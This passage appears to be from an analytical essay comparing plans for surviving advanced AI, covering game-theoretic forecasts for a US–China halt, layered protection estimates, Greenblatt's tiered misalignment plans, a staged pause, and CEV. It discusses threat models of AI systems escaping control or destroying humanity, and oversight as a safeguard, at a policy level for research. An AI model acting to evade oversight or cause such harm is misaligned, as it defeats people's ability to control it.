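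The table also uses the same probability of consensus for every plan, but consensus is more likely if people work for it. Suppose the chance of consensus is 20 percent if nobody works for it and 50 percent if governments adopt plan C. Plan C then succeeds about 48 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for plan D.

Forecasts can change the odds in the same way. Suppose two governments each gain 10 if both join a halt, lose 5 if they join alone, and otherwise gain nothing. If a government thinks the other will join with probability q, it expects 10q − 5(1 − q) from joining, so it should join if q is above one third. If experts persuade both governments that the chance of the other joining is 30 percent, neither joins, whereas both join if the experts persuade them it is 40 percent. In the first case, the pessimistic experts will seem to have been right, though their forecast helped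 cause the result.

This may already be happening with AI. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) describes a prevailing assumption that cooperation with Beijing on these risks is impossible. She writes that American AI companies cite China as their reason for racing, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. Estimates of political feasibility can also change quickly. On a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains why he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt AI 2040's plan.

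However, if a government would lose by joining even when the other government joined too, a more hopeful forecast would not give it a reason to sign. Planners should therefore ask whether governments stay out because they doubt each other or because they don't want the agreement, since a more hopeful forecast would help only with the doubt.

### When plans help each other and when they conflict

Cappelen and colleagues treat their four ways to survive as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. In one of their examples, an optimist about alignment gives scientific barriers a 10 percent chance of success, a ban 20 percent, safe goals 50 percent and oversight 40 percent, each assuming that the earlier layers have failed. The chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. If a ban had no chance of success, it would be 27 percent. So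 even someone who thinks a ban will probably fail can have a good reason to work for one.

That benefit disappears if work on a ban weakens another layer too much. If it took so many good researchers away from alignment that the chance of safe goals fell from 50 to 35 percent, the risk of destruction would rise to about 28 percent. The layers may also fail together, since hostility between the United States and China could both prevent a halt and make deterrence less stable.

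Plans combine well when they need the same preparations. For example, governments could use the same chip-tracking methods to enforce a halt, check a rival's data centres under a system of deterrence, or investigate an accident.

Plans can also serve as fallbacks for one another. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks several plans by how much political support they require. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years for safety work, while support from the American government alone might provide one to three. A leading company acting by itself might have only two to nine months. With even less support, a small team inside a company would have to work with limited computing power. People can aim for the most demanding plan and still prepare for the others, provided they decide early enough when to switch.

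AI 2040 is itself a staged plan. As Alexander explains it, the United States and China would keep developing AI under inspection, then pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. If the agreement broke down after eight years, people would still have the research done by then. The halt that Scher and colleagues want would stop development much earlier, which would reduce the danger of losing control during the agreement but also provide less help from AI. Governments can't do both, and the choice depends on how soon they expect the agreement to fail and how well they can guard expert-level systems.

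Even measures with the same aim can conflict. AI 2040 would have developers publish their research so outsiders could check it. In the discussion of the proposal, one reader argued that governments should instead restrict the sharing of new methods, because someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to make large data centres unnecessary. The reply was that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether systems were safe. The choice depends on whether secret cheating by developers, which publication would help expose, is a greater danger than the spread of the knowledge itself.

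Cappelen and colleagues give a more troubling example. An AI system is about to destroy a small city, but a safety measure stops it. Because no disaster occurred, governments don't ban further development, and a later system destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They accept that preventing a given accident avoids its harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They suggest that safety researchers should also prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. Investigating and publicising near misses would do this while keeping the safety measures.

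### Questions to ask about a proposal

These questions bring together the points above in an order that makes each answer useful for the next.

1. What exactly must people agree on, which people, and by when?
2. How often have people managed something similar, and how much does the answer depend on the cases chosen?
3. What happens if the agreement is partial, late or temporary?
4. How likely are the alternatives to work, judged by the same standards?
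5. What does the attempt cost, and which other plans does it help or hinder?
6. What early sign would show that the plan is failing, and what would people do then?

The halt agreement needs a few governments to accept a common rule, possibly within several years, and its closest precedents are scarce and discouraging. Even a short halt would provide time for research, but one successful violation could defeat its purpose. The alternatives have hardly any record against superintelligence. Governments can start tracking chips and testing ways to verify limits without committing to a full halt, and most of that work would also help other plans. If they still have no binding limits when small groups become able to train dangerous systems, they will need to rely on defence and oversight. The halt is therefore worth preparing for as part of a staged plan, but depending on it alone would be reckless.

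CEV needs people's improved wishes to overlap, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely that is. A small overlap would only limit what the system did, but a mistake in working out people's wishes might be impossible to correct. People would also have to know how to control a superintelligence before they could use CEV, so they would still need a plan for getting that far. Once they had, bargaining between people with different values would be a less ambitious alternative to CEV. Researchers could look for an early warning by applying several reasonable methods of extrapolation to small moral questions. If the answers differed greatly, people would have good reason to leave the larger questions to negotiation.
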